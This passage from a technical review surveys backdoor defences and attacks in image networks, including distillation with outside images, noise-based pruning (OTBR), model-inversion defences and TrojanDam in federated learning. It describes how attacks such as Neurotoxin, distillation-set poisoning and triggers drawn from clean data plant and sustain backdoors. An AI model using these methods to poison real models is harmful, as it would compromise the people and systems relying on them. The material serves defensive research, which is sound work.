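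*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which studies networks that sort images into groups without labels, reports an experiment that better isolates the effect of the student's starting weights. The student started from the attacked network but learned from a clean teacher, using clean unlabelled images amounting to about 10% of the dataset. The share of triggered images placed in the right group rose from 73.3% to 85.8%. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a trigger embedded too deeply for a little clean data to remove, though some may be ordinary clustering mistakes.

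*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) makes the same point about encoders, networks that turn images into features for other tasks. It argues that a student copied from a poisoned encoder inherits the poisoned features, while a blank student is safer but less accurate. Its compromise is to train the student on a small clean set before distillation. A partial reset is also a compromise, but it requires no clean data beforehand.

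### Watermark removal came first

The owner of a network can plant a backdoor as a watermark and later use the trigger to prove that a copy is stolen. A thief who wants to remove the watermark has the same problem as a defender who wants to remove a malicious backdoor. Two groups had already removed watermarks with unlabelled data in 2019 when Pang and colleagues described their method as the first backdoor defence to use such data.

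In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues queried a watermarked network with public unlabelled images and trained a new network on its outputs. They needed 50,000 queries and only the top class for each. They gave an early version of the argument above, that the copy learns only the normal behaviour because the queries contain no watermark. However, their images resembled the original training data.

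In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) used images less related to the task. They used the watermarked network to label images from STL-10 (100,000 unlabelled photographs) or a downsampled ImageNet, then fine-tuned the same network on these labels at a high learning rate. They did not have to reset any weights. Training a network on its own top predicted class still produces a nonzero error whenever the network is less than fully confident, as is often the case with unfamiliar images.

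Without labelled data, every watermark fell below the level at which an owner could claim the network. That level was 20% for most of the watermarks on CIFAR-10, a more lenient target than that of most backdoor defences. With the better image source for each of four watermark types, clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 to 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

*REFIT* also provides the clearest evidence that a network can learn the main task from outside images. A network trained from scratch on STL-10 images, labelled by a CIFAR-10 network with a pattern watermark, reached 89.86% accuracy, against 93.23% for the original. STL-10's classes largely overlap with those of CIFAR-10 but barely overlap with those of CIFAR-100, for which the same procedure reached only 58.07%, against 73.83%. When Chen and colleagues used graded outputs instead of top-class labels, the new network tended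 to keep more of the watermark, which fits the later findings of Hong and colleagues.

### Distillation defences and attacks since 2025

Few of the recent defences rely on outside images. *REFINE* (2025) leaves the suspect network unchanged and trains a module that transforms each image before it reaches the network, using the network's predictions on unlabelled images as labels. With images from CINIC-10, the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 1.40%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 88.39%. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so the shift is much milder than with traffic signs.

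Other methods combine distillation with trusted data. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) assumes that the defender controls training and has a small set of clean images. Huo and Wolter noticed that a backdoored network usually gives a triggered image's true class the second-highest probability. They therefore train a second network on the first one's probabilities with the labelled class left out, then let the two learn from each other on the clean images. *BeDKD* (2025) instead uses distillation to preserve the backdoor in a copy of the network, while a few mislabelled clean images disrupt the copy's normal behaviour. The copy then helps to identify poisoned data.

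Collecting images from the internet gives an attacker another way to plant a backdoor. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added images containing a trigger to the distillation set, after altering them so that a clean teacher assigned them to the target class. The student acquired a backdoor that its teacher did not have. A defender who gathers unlabelled images therefore has to trust their source.

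*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption that harmless images contain no trigger. The attacker looks for a pattern that already occurs in a few per cent of clean training images, such as a particular look in the bottom-right corner or a broad layout of light and dark. The attacker then relabels those images as the target class, and later activates the backdoor by imposing the same pattern on any image.

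Distilling an ImageNet network on clean images reduced the success rates of four ordinary attacks from over 97% to below 1%, but the new attack still worked on more than 96% of triggered images. Its success rate was 100% after distillation on COCO, a separate collection of everyday scenes. In the ImageNet experiments, the students learned partly from true labels. Giving these labels more weight in a smaller student cut the success rate of the attack's corner version from 94.83% to 52.51%, but a defender with only unlabelled images cannot do this.

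Attack success fell to zero when Lee and colleagues distilled on 50 ImageNet classes that excluded the target class. They attribute this to the loss of the images that carry the pattern. But the pattern also occurs in images of other classes, so attack success may have fallen because the student had no target class to predict.

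## Experiments that use noise or synthetic images instead of real data

Distillation needs images, though they don't have to be labelled. A defender with no suitable images can still inspect the network's weights, train the network on noise, or use it to synthesise substitutes for its training data.

### A baseline without any inputs

Channel-Lipschitzness pruning (CLP) uses only the weights. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, which also introduced trigger-activated change, reason that a trigger is a small change to an image with a large effect on the output, so the channels that respond to it must be unusually sensitive. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between the change in its output and the change in the image. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ it cannot exceed

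$$\|w_k^{(l)}\|\,\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)}),$$

where $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the same product, so CLP only has to compare the norms of their own weights. It removes every channel more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average, with $u=3$ on CIFAR-10.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-18, this lowered average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.67 percentage points. A defence that adds noise or synthetic images has to improve on these results to justify using them.

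### Random unlearning

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, use noise to find the neurons to prune. Their defence, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), begins with "random unlearning", which trains the model on images of random pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a random class label. By default, this takes 20 training steps with 256 new images in each.

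Training maximises the loss on these labels, whereas SEAM minimises the loss on wrong ones. The difference matters. Averaged over random labels from $C$ classes, a step of maximisation pushes the score of class $k$ on a noise image by an amount proportional to

$$p_k - \frac{1}{C},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network already gives that class. With ten classes, a class at 40% goes up and a class at 5% goes down. Minimising the loss would even out the probabilities, but maximising it makes the network more confident in whichever class it already favours.

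Lin and colleagues found that clean accuracy and attack success both fell in the first few steps. With more steps, accuracy stayed low but attack success became high, as it also did when they maximised the loss on clean images. The resulting network is therefore no use as a repaired model. OTBR compares it with the original to see which neurons moved, then discards it. The measure is neuron weight change, the sum of the absolute changes in all of a neuron's weights:

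$$\mathrm{NWC}_j = \|\theta_{\text{unlearned},j}-\theta_{\text{backdoored},j}\|_1 .$$

The key measurement compares these changes with those from poison unlearning, which requires the trigger because it maximises the loss on real triggered images until the backdoor stops working. For a patch attack and a blended attack, neurons in the last convolutional layer that changed more under random unlearning also tended to change more under poison unlearning. Lin and colleagues plot this correlation but give no coefficient, so its strength is hard to judge.

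The idea comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which found a similar correlation between clean and poison unlearning for four attacks. They attribute this to both procedures mainly altering how neurons respond to triggered images. Poison unlearning lowers these responses, while clean unlearning raises them until they outweigh the responses that the main task needs.

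A less specific explanation is that some neurons may change a lot under almost any training, since a weight's gradient is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. The ranking would then pick out influential neurons in general, including many that the main task needs. The pruning results suggest that this is at least partly true.

### Pruning and fusion

OTBR takes the original network and zeroes the 5% of neurons whose weights changed most. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, this removed the backdoor for all four attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 52 points. A defender with clean images could recover the accuracy by fine-tuning. OTBR instead merges the pruned network with the backdoored one.

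Averaging the weights of the pruned and original networks directly would restore half of the backdoor, so OTBR first fills the gaps left by pruning. It does this with optimal transport, a method for moving mass from one set of places to another over the smallest total distance. In each layer, every neuron of the pruned network supplies the same mass, and every position in the original network receives mass in proportion to its neuron weight change. OTBR measures each move by the squared distance between the two neurons' weights. Each position's new weights are then an average of the weights of the neurons that sent mass to it.

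Suppose three neurons changed by 1, 1 and 8 units and OTBR pruned the third. The third position must receive 80% of the mass, but each neuron supplies only a third, so most of what fills the gap has to come from the two surviving neurons. The final network is

$$\theta^* = \lambda\,\tilde\theta_{\text{pruned}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}},$$

where $\tilde\theta_{\text{pruned}}$ is the refilled network and $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default.

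The ablation compared the pruned network, a plain average and the full method. The LF attack uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger, and the SSBA attack uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Attack | No defence | Pruning only | Plain average | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.32% / 95.03% | 84.98% / 1.56% | 91.30% / 81.13% | 90.11% / 1.08% |
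| Blended | 93.47% / 99.92% | 69.08% / 4.71% | 92.06% / 16.76% | 92.01% / 1.64% |
| LF | 93.19% / 99.28% | 54.15% / 0.83% | 90.97% / 60.40% | 87.68% / 9.69% |
| SSBA | 92.88% / 97.86% | 40.58% / 0.02% | 89.84% / 40.57% | 85.27% / 9.54% |

Lin and colleagues tried using uniform or random values instead of the weight changes as the mass to be received, but the fusion did not work consistently. The weight changes therefore evidently carry some information about the backdoor.

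They also varied which classes they drew the labels from. Using only the first five of the ten classes worked about as well as using all ten, but smaller ranges could fail. The target class was always the first class, so every range included it, and the test can't show whether random unlearning would work if the labels left it out.

### How OTBR compares with the baseline

The main experiments test 16 combinations of seven attacks and three datasets on a PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. Lin and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack success rate ends below 20% and clean accuracy falls by less than ten points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases and CLP in two. The best of the five defences that used clean data, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, succeeded in ten with 5% of the training data.

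| Dataset | No defence | CLP | OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.31% / 97.15% | 90.11% / 75.02% | 88.62% / 5.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.39% / 95.25% | 55.48% / 90.69% | 64.06% / 3.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.31% / 99.21% | 56.19% / 80.82% | 53.83% / 0.82% |

CLP does far worse here than in Zheng and colleagues' own tests, and the network seems to be a large part of the reason. Zheng and colleagues had already found that the best threshold depends on the architecture and is about 9 for a VGG-16. When Lin and colleagues switched to an ordinary ResNet-18, CLP reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 9.02% and that of an input-aware attack to 1.66%, against 8.07% and 2.20% for OTBR. CLP also kept almost seven percentage points more clean accuracy than OTBR in the patch case. The noise therefore adds almost nothing in these two ResNet-18 tests, although it adds a lot on the original network.

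OTBR also failed in a later test on larger images, in which Lee and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Attack success stayed at 99.3% for a patch attack, 99.1% for a blended attack, 98.4% for a reflection attack and 90.8% for WaNet, while clean accuracy dropped from about 76% to between 54.3% and 71.6%. CLP removed the patch backdoor completely and reduced WaNet's success rate to 13.7%, but left the blended and reflection attacks above 87%. Lee and colleagues tested only the complete OTBR defence, so their results don't show whether the noise, the pruning or the fusion caused the failure.

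### Synthesising images from the suspect network

Model inversion tries to recover information about a network's training images from the trained network. The simplest version picks a class $y$ and adjusts the pixels of an image $x$ to minimise $L(f(x),y)$ until the network confidently assigns $x$ to that class. For networks trained on colour photographs, the result usually looks like noise.

Better versions search through the outputs of a generator, a network that turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator $D$, cannot tell from real ones. An earlier method called GMI minimises

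$$L\big(f(G(z)),y\big) - D\big(G(z)\big),$$

so that the image both belongs to class $y$ according to the suspect network and looks real to the discriminator.

I-BAU needs images to search for possible triggers. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) supplied it with synthetic images made by model inversion. They found two problems, added a term to the inversion to address each, and called the resulting method FRED.

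The first problem is that tiny changes can flip the network's prediction on a synthetic image. I-BAU finds one of these changes instead of the trigger and trains the network to resist it. FRED therefore rewards synthetic images for which the network's outputs stay the same under the most disruptive shared perturbation it can find.

The second concerns the weights. The network has already fitted its real training images, so their loss gradients are close to zero. Synthetic images often have larger gradients, and fine-tuning on them makes the network forget its main task. FRED penalises

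$$\big\|\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)\big\|_1 .$$

I-BAU needs images that preserve the main task while it tries to remove the backdoor, which is the reverse of what SEAM needs from its forgetting images. On GTSRB with a square trigger, GMI images led to 86.52% clean accuracy and 10.06% attack success. With both new terms, clean accuracy was 94.49% and attack success was 5.90%.

FRED requires outside images, but only to train the generator. Chen and colleagues used STL-10 photographs for a CIFAR-10 network, Chinese traffic signs for a network that classifies German ones, and pictures of celebrities for a face-recognition network. The defender has to know roughly what the suspect network classifies, and a collection of similar images has to exist already.

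### Keeping the trigger out of the images

Inversion could in principle reproduce the trigger, because a backdoored network strongly associates it with the target class. Training on the resulting images with that label would then strengthen the backdoor. To check for this, Chen and colleagues trained a trigger detector, which found no triggers in 100 synthetic images per class from GTSRB networks with four kinds of backdoor. When they poisoned half of the generator's training images, the detector flagged only 2% of the generated images.

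They also prove that a properly trained GAN cannot generate backdoored images, because the generator and discriminator would not be in equilibrium. But the proof rules out only equilibria that hold to within a tiny tolerance, which is below $10^{-79}$ for a generator with 100 random inputs whose output never changes by more than its input does. No real GAN gets that close to equilibrium, so the theorem offers little practical reassurance.

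A simpler explanation is probably enough, since the generator learned from clean images and can hardly draw a pattern it has never seen. The evidence is also limited because the detector had learned to recognise the attackers' own triggers, not trigger-free images that the network treats as triggers. The image patches that carried a backdoor into distilled students also contained no trigger.

Distillation on synthetic images can pass a backdoor from teacher to student when the images don't come from a generator trained on clean images. Hong and colleagues tested two distillation methods that synthesise images on which teacher and student disagree. A student without the backdoor disagrees with its teacher most sharply on triggered images, so these methods can end up producing images that resemble triggered ones. One of the methods passed on a patch backdoor with 96.9% attack success.

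Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, use the same kind of search but add a second generator, which produces small patches that the student learns to ignore, because they expect the backdoor to transfer otherwise. Over nine combinations of attack and trigger size on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 87.31% to 1.59%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.68 points. Every trigger was a patch of at most 5×5 pixels, which is also the size that the second generator produces, so the defence's design included useful information about the triggers. DHBE took about six hours, compared with roughly three seconds for OTBR.

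### Synthetic, outside and clean images compared

Chen and colleagues ran I-BAU with five sources of images and compared the results with CLP. The table shows averages over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB. The clean and synthetic sets had 40 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 20 on GTSRB. The outside set contained all the images used to train the generator, and the suspect network labelled them.

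| Source of images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.8% | 97.3% | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Clean training images | 85.0% | 7.1% | 96.6% | 4.5% |
| Real outside images | 48.0% | 15.8% | 63.2% | 32.0% |
| Noise-like inversion | 45.6% | 25.4% | 62.8% | 25.9% |
| GMI | 79.1% | 10.4% | 88.1% | 21.9% |
| FRED | 81.0% | 6.1% | 93.0% | 7.1% |
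| None (CLP) | 58.0% | 32.2% | 67.8% | 29.3% |

FRED performed nearly as well as clean data on both datasets. On the face-recognition network, however, a blended attack still succeeded 52% of the time after FRED, and 44% of the time even with clean images.

The poor result for real outside images is due more to I-BAU than to the images. In *REFIT*, STL-10 photographs were enough to train a new CIFAR-10 classifier to almost 90% accuracy, but I-BAU with the same collection leaves an average accuracy of 48.0%. Chen and colleagues point out that the suspect network may assign few or no outside images to some classes. Inversion avoids this problem because it produces a fixed number of images for each class.

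### Realism, variety and distance from the task

Realism mainly helps the defender keep clean accuracy. In the table, moving from noise-like inversion to GMI raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 33 points. But when Chen and colleagues used a stronger generator to produce almost perfect traffic signs, average attack success was still more than ten times as high as with clean images. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with two synthesis methods. The one with better-looking images gave a student with 89.1% accuracy instead of 82.7%, but a whole-image backdoor survived in both students, with attack success of 99.0% and 93.9%.

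OTBR can work without realistic images because it uses the noise only to rank neurons, and the clean accuracy comes from the original weights. Lin and colleagues do not report results for the full defence with photographs instead of noise, so realistic inputs might still produce a better ranking. The TrojanDam experiments compare noise with natural images directly, but in federated learning.

The distance between the outside images and the task's data seems to matter less than one might expect, at least when those images are used only to train a generator. Chen and colleagues tested four image collections against an input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 and measured each collection's distance from CIFAR-10.

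| Images used to train the generator | Distance | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 324 | 87% | 1% |
| STL-10 | 3,486 | 85% | 5% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,845 | 80% | 24% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4,068 | 89% | 2% |

The most distant collection gave the highest accuracy. Caltech-256 gave the lowest, and Chen and colleagues suspect that its 30,609 images were too few to train the generator well. However, all four collections consist of photographs of objects, and the three outside ones are about equally distant. Nobody has run this test with a generator trained on, say, traffic signs or medical scans.

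There is even less evidence on variety. Caltech-256 has more classes than the other three, so having many classes is not enough. Results on GTSRB improved as the number of synthetic images per class rose to about 20, then levelled off. A few real images may help more than additional synthetic ones. With one clean image per class, I-BAU left the CIFAR-10 network with 52% accuracy and 18% attack success. Adding 20 FRED images per class, which Chen and colleagues matched to the network's internal features for the real image, raised accuracy to 85% and cut attack success to 1%, slightly better than using 20 clean images per class.

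## Experiments that train a federated model on mislabelled outside images

The defences described so far repair a network after it has been trained. In federated learning, an attacker can reinsert a backdoor in later rounds after the server has removed it. TrojanDam's training on mislabelled OOD images is meant to prevent the model from learning the backdoor at all.

### How one client in ten can plant a backdoor

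If one of ten clients is malicious, averaging reduces its changes to a tenth of their size in the global model. But these changes add up over the rounds unless the honest clients change the same weights back.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a backdoor works once a certain weight $w$ has moved from 0 to 1. In each round the attacker returns a model with $w=1$, and each honest client moves the weight a fraction $h$ of the way back to 0. The average of the ten models is then

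$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \tfrac{1}{10}(1-w_t) - \tfrac{9}{10}\,h\,w_t .$$

If $h=0$, the weight covers a tenth of the remaining distance each round and is 90% of the way there after 22 rounds. If $h$ is larger, the weight settles at $1/(1+9h)$, which is 0.53 for $h=0.1$ and 0.18 for $h=0.5$. Once the attacker leaves, the weight shrinks by the fraction $h$ per round, so it falls by more than half in seven rounds if $h=0.1$ and doesn't change if $h=0$.

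Redundant neurons are the weights for which $h$ is close to zero. There are many of them, because a few weights account for most of the length of a typical honest update.

### Neurotoxin

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) based an attack on this observation. The attacker uses the previous round's combined update to predict what honest clients will do next, finds the $k$% of weights that update changed most, and sets the poisoned gradient to zero on those weights. This adds one line of code to an existing attack.

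In a model trained on Reddit comments to predict the next word, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% 11 rounds after the attacker stopped, while the Neurotoxin backdoor's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds by the same measure and the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 122.

One defence in the same paper resembles the later TrojanDam. When the server added a little random noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, and the Neurotoxin backdoor's fell from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the noise weakened the Neurotoxin backdoor more because honest clients had hardly changed its weights before. If so, a server can weaken such a backdoor by disturbing the weights that honest clients hardly change.

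These experiments measure how long a backdoor lasts after an attack, whereas Dai and colleagues measured how fast it grows during one. In the run described earlier, where Neurotoxin built the backdoor faster than ordinary poisoned training did, the backdoor grew faster as the attacker avoided a larger share of the most heavily updated weights.

The early advantage doesn't seem to last. Dai and colleagues also ran attacks for 600 rounds against a server that only limited the size of updates. Averaged over four kinds of trigger, the final attack success rate was 76.6% with Neurotoxin and 77.7% with PGD, which can change any weight but keeps its update within a set distance of the global model. Given enough time, an attacker apparently doesn't need to pick out the redundant weights, perhaps because ordinary training ends up using them anyway.

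*FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence, still attributes Neurotoxin's persistence to honest clients rarely updating the weights it targets. This explanation omits the honest clients' training settings, which also affect $h$. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, re-examined A3FL, an attack whose published test sharply lowered the honest clients' learning rate just as the attack began. When they held the rate constant at 0.02, attack success after the attack fell by about 42%, and the time it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%. Clean accuracy dropped by up to 9.7%. How often honest clients update a given weight may therefore depend on their learning rate.

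### One round of TrojanDam

The server holds two sets of OOD images. The first, the flood data, provides the disturbance. At the start of each round, the server adds new random noise to every flood image and draws a new label for it from the $C$ classes of the main task:

$$D_f=\{(x_i+n_i,\;y_i)\},\qquad n_i\sim U[-0.5,\,0.5],\qquad y_i\sim U\{1,\dots,C\}.$$

As in the centralised experiment, the fresh labels keep the residuals large.

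The second set, the shadow data, stands in for the clients' images. The server labels it with the current global model $G^t$,

$$D_s=\{(x_j,\;G^t(x_j))\},$$

and chooses the images so that every class is equally common. Their residuals are small, so they mostly hold the model's existing behaviour in place.

The substitution depends on networks' tendency to make confident predictions about unfamiliar images. Dai and colleagues took 300 CIFAR-10 images from six classes and paired each with a CIFAR-100 image that the model assigned to the same class. The network's internal representations of the paired images clustered together. Attackers use a similar substitute in DarkFed, one of the attacks that Lachnit and Karame tested. Malicious clients with no task data train on synthetic data and keep their model's outputs close to the global model's, so that clean accuracy stays high.

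The server next decides which weights to train. It computes the gradient of the loss twice, once on both sets together and once on the shadow data alone, and gives each convolution kernel $K_i$ the score

$$k_i=\mathrm{Avg}\Big(\nabla_{K_i}L(D_f\cup D_s)-\nabla_{K_i}L(D_s)\Big).$$

It then selects the highest-scoring kernels until they make up a share $\epsilon$ (15% by default) of the parameters outside the final classifier layer. A high score is supposed to indicate a kernel that the random labels would change a lot and the main task only a little. However, the formula averages signed differences, so large positive and negative differences within a kernel can cancel. Averaging their absolute values would avoid this.

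Starting from $w'=G^t$, the server trains on both sets while penalising movement away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}(w')=L(w';\,D_f\cup D_s)+\lambda\,\|w'-G^t\|_2,\qquad w'\leftarrow w'-\eta\,P\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(w')\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and $P$ sets the gradient to zero everywhere except in the selected kernels and their normalisation parameters. Because the penalty uses the distance rather than its square, it pulls the weights back with the same force however far they have moved.

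Batch-normalisation layers rescale activations using a running mean and variance that they collect during training, and noisy outside images shift both. The server therefore saves these statistics before training on the images and restores them before sending the model out. None of TrojanDam's ablations removes this step, but Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a similar one in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*. Their server briefly trains each client's model to raise its loss on ten clean images, then uses the size of the rise to identify attackers. Average attack success was 0.83% when the server restored the original statistics before measuring the rise, and 29.00% when it did not.

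The clients train from $w'$ as usual, and client $i$ returns an update $\Delta_i$. The server shortens any update that is longer than the average length $\gamma$ and then averages them:

$$G^{t+1}=w'+\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\;\|\Delta_i\|/\gamma)},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}\|\Delta_i\| .$$

A very long malicious update raises the limit that the server applies to it. If nine honest updates have length 1 and the attacker's has length 10, the limit $\gamma$, which is the mean length, is 1.9, and the attacker still gets almost twice the influence of an honest client. With the median, the limit would be 1.

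### Six hundred rounds of attack

The main tests simulate 100 clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten chosen at random each round. The server uses 800 flood images and 300 shadow images, all from CIFAR-100. It starts the defence at round 400, when clean accuracy is only about 78%, and the attack starts at round 430. Dai and colleagues didn't start earlier because honest updates before then were so large that backdoors were weak anyway.

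In most tests, exactly one of the ten clients in every round is malicious, for 600 rounds. This is a demanding scenario because it corresponds to an attacker who controls about ten of the 100 devices. An attacker with a single device would take part in only about one round in ten. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) mostly select malicious clients at random in *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated backdoors, because they consider that more practical.

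The table gives attack success averaged over the last 20 rounds. Deepsight compares the predictions and output layers of the clients' models. FLAME removes outlying updates, then clips the rest and adds noise. Chameleon trains the attacker's model so that its internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of the target class, while CerP and PFedBA optimise the trigger itself. The distributed attack gives each malicious client a different piece of the trigger. "No defence" includes TrojanDam's limit on the length of updates.

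| Attack | No defence | Deepsight | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, blended | 78.73% | 41.70% | 89.02% | 43.32% | 9.79% |
| Neurotoxin, blended | 79.49% | 42.44% | 88.84% | 46.60% | 10.00% |
| Neurotoxin, semantic | 64.42% | 67.40% | 67.40% | 51.84% | 14.92% |
| Neurotoxin, source-specific | 95.11% | 88.68% | 0.25% | 1.54% | 1.10% |
| Chameleon, blended | 78.91% | 43.74% | 88.99% | 40.77% | 22.60% |
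| Chameleon, edge-case | 51.66% | 39.75% | 73.66% | 12.89% | 20.67% |
| CerP (100 rounds) | 79.09% | 45.81% | 90.99% | 41.69% | 30.76% |
| PFedBA (100 rounds) | 97.47% | 82.68% | 98.99% | 96.57% | 35.97% |
| Distributed, 40% of clients malicious | 96.84% | 90.37% | 99.07% | 40.12% | 29.58% |

TrojanDam had the lowest attack success rate of nine defences in 11 of the 14 single-client tests. It reduced clean accuracy by an average of about 1.5 percentage points compared with no defence.

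An attack success rate near 10% may mean that the model has no working backdoor. Dai and colleagues describe such results as close to random guessing, but a model with 88% clean accuracy isn't guessing. In their tests on handwritten digits from EMNIST, several defences ended at almost exactly 10.0%, with clean accuracy above 99%. About a tenth of the test digits belong to each class, so the measure probably includes images that already belong to the target class.

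The results for optimised triggers are weaker than a comparison with the other results suggests, because these attacks ran for only 100 rounds. PFedBA's success rate had already reached 35.97% by then and might have kept rising.

### Larger groups of attackers

When 40% of the clients in each round used Neurotoxin to plant a blended backdoor, TrojanDam limited attack success to 15.62%. With the same share of malicious clients, the distributed attack reached 29.58% success against TrojanDam. FoolsGold, a defence that detects clients whose updates are suspiciously similar, did better against both attacks, limiting their success to 13.10% and 10.38% respectively.

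The two attacks differ in their triggers and training methods as well as in whether the trigger is split, so comparing them doesn't show whether splitting makes an attack harder for TrojanDam to stop. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, isolated the effect of splitting in 875 federated runs. Adding attackers raised average attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up. With the same attackers and equal tuning of both versions, splitting the trigger changed average attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Splitting raised attack success when the pieces lay in the corners of the image, but not in the compact layout of the original distributed attack.

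They also found that models trained on separate pieces often respond to one piece alone. The most effective single piece was typically 86% as successful as the full trigger. Dai and colleagues give one figure for the distributed attack, so it is unclear how well TrojanDam suppresses the separate pieces.

### Other networks, datasets and starting times

On other networks, TrojanDam worked best against the semantic backdoor. When this backdoor was planted with Neurotoxin, attack success was 0.19% on a ResNet-34 and 0.48% on a VGG-16. The blended backdoor was harder to suppress, and its attack success on the ResNet-34 ended between 27.7% and 29.9%, depending on the attack. For a source-specific backdoor planted with Neurotoxin on the ResNet-34, attack success was 18.35% with TrojanDam and 0.34% with BackdoorIndicator.

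On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the outside data, none of nine combinations of attack and trigger exceeded a 3.7% success rate. Clean accuracy fell more, by about four percentage points in the worst cases.

TrojanDam also remained effective when the clients' data were more uneven and the attacker used a higher learning rate. In the worst of nine such settings on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 23.45% against TrojanDam, compared with 80.39% against BackdoorIndicator.

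The attack's early start probably accounts for part of TrojanDam's lead, because honest updates differ more from one another early in training, which makes attackers harder to spot. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested FLAME and BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 with an attack that began at round 1,000 and lasted 200 rounds. When the attackers used ordinary poisoned training and the clients' data were mildly uneven, the attack success rate was 9.9% with FLAME and 9.4% with BackdoorIndicator. With more uneven data, it rose to 87.2% and 35.3%, respectively. These attacks were simpler than those in the table, so timing alone doesn't explain the difference from the table's results.

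FLAME often did worse than no defence in Dai and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that it rejects honest clients, which gives an attacker who passes the filter a larger share of the average. In Li and colleagues' mildest setting, FLAME wrongly excluded 33.4% of honest clients.

### Photographs, digits and noise

Dai and colleagues varied the source of both image sets in a test where the Chameleon attack planted a blended backdoor. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 78.91%. The 300K Random collection contains miscellaneous photographs.

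| Flood images | Shadow images from CIFAR-100 | Shadow images from 300K Random |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 22.58% | 22.91% |
| 300K Random | 28.59% | 22.90% |
| Random noise | 55.65% | 63.31% |
| EMNIST | 64.97% | 72.11% |

The source of the flood images matters far more than which photographs serve as shadow images. Dai and colleagues conclude that flood images need rich visual content, which handwritten characters on a plain background lack. They didn't use EMNIST or noise as shadow images, because the model's predictions on them would have been too uniform to supply labels for every class.

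The experiments on EMNIST count against another possible explanation, that handwritten characters failed as flood images for CIFAR-10 because they are much further from it than CIFAR-100 photographs are. Those experiments reversed the roles of the two collections, so the main task was to read digits and the flood images were CIFAR-10 photographs. TrojanDam reduced attack success from 100% to between 10.3% and 18.6%. If distance from the main task were decisive, the defence should have failed here too.

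Surprisingly, EMNIST did worse than noise alone. The server adds noise to every flood image, so the EMNIST images contained both noise and characters, and the characters seem to have made them less useful. Perhaps a model can recognise a character under the noise and learn to treat all such images as a separate group, without disturbing the weights that process photographs.

The test may also favour photographs, because a CIFAR-100 photograph with noise over it looks rather like a CIFAR-10 photograph with a blended trigger. According to the linear theory, images whose gradients resemble those of triggered inputs should work best. Repeating the comparison with a small patch as the trigger would show whether photographs keep their advantage.

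### How long the protection lasts

Adding more flood images delays the backdoor but reduces clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues measured the delay for a blended backdoor planted with Neurotoxin by recording the first round in which attack success reached 35%.

| Flood images | Round in which attack success reached 35% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 588 | 89.02% |
| 400 | 1,874 | 87.62% |
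| 600 | 1,990 | 87.02% |
| 800 | 2,104 | 86.67% |

Without an attack or the defence, clean accuracy was 90.18%. Increasing the number of images from 200 to 400 brings most of the benefit, and each further 200 images adds little more than 100 rounds.

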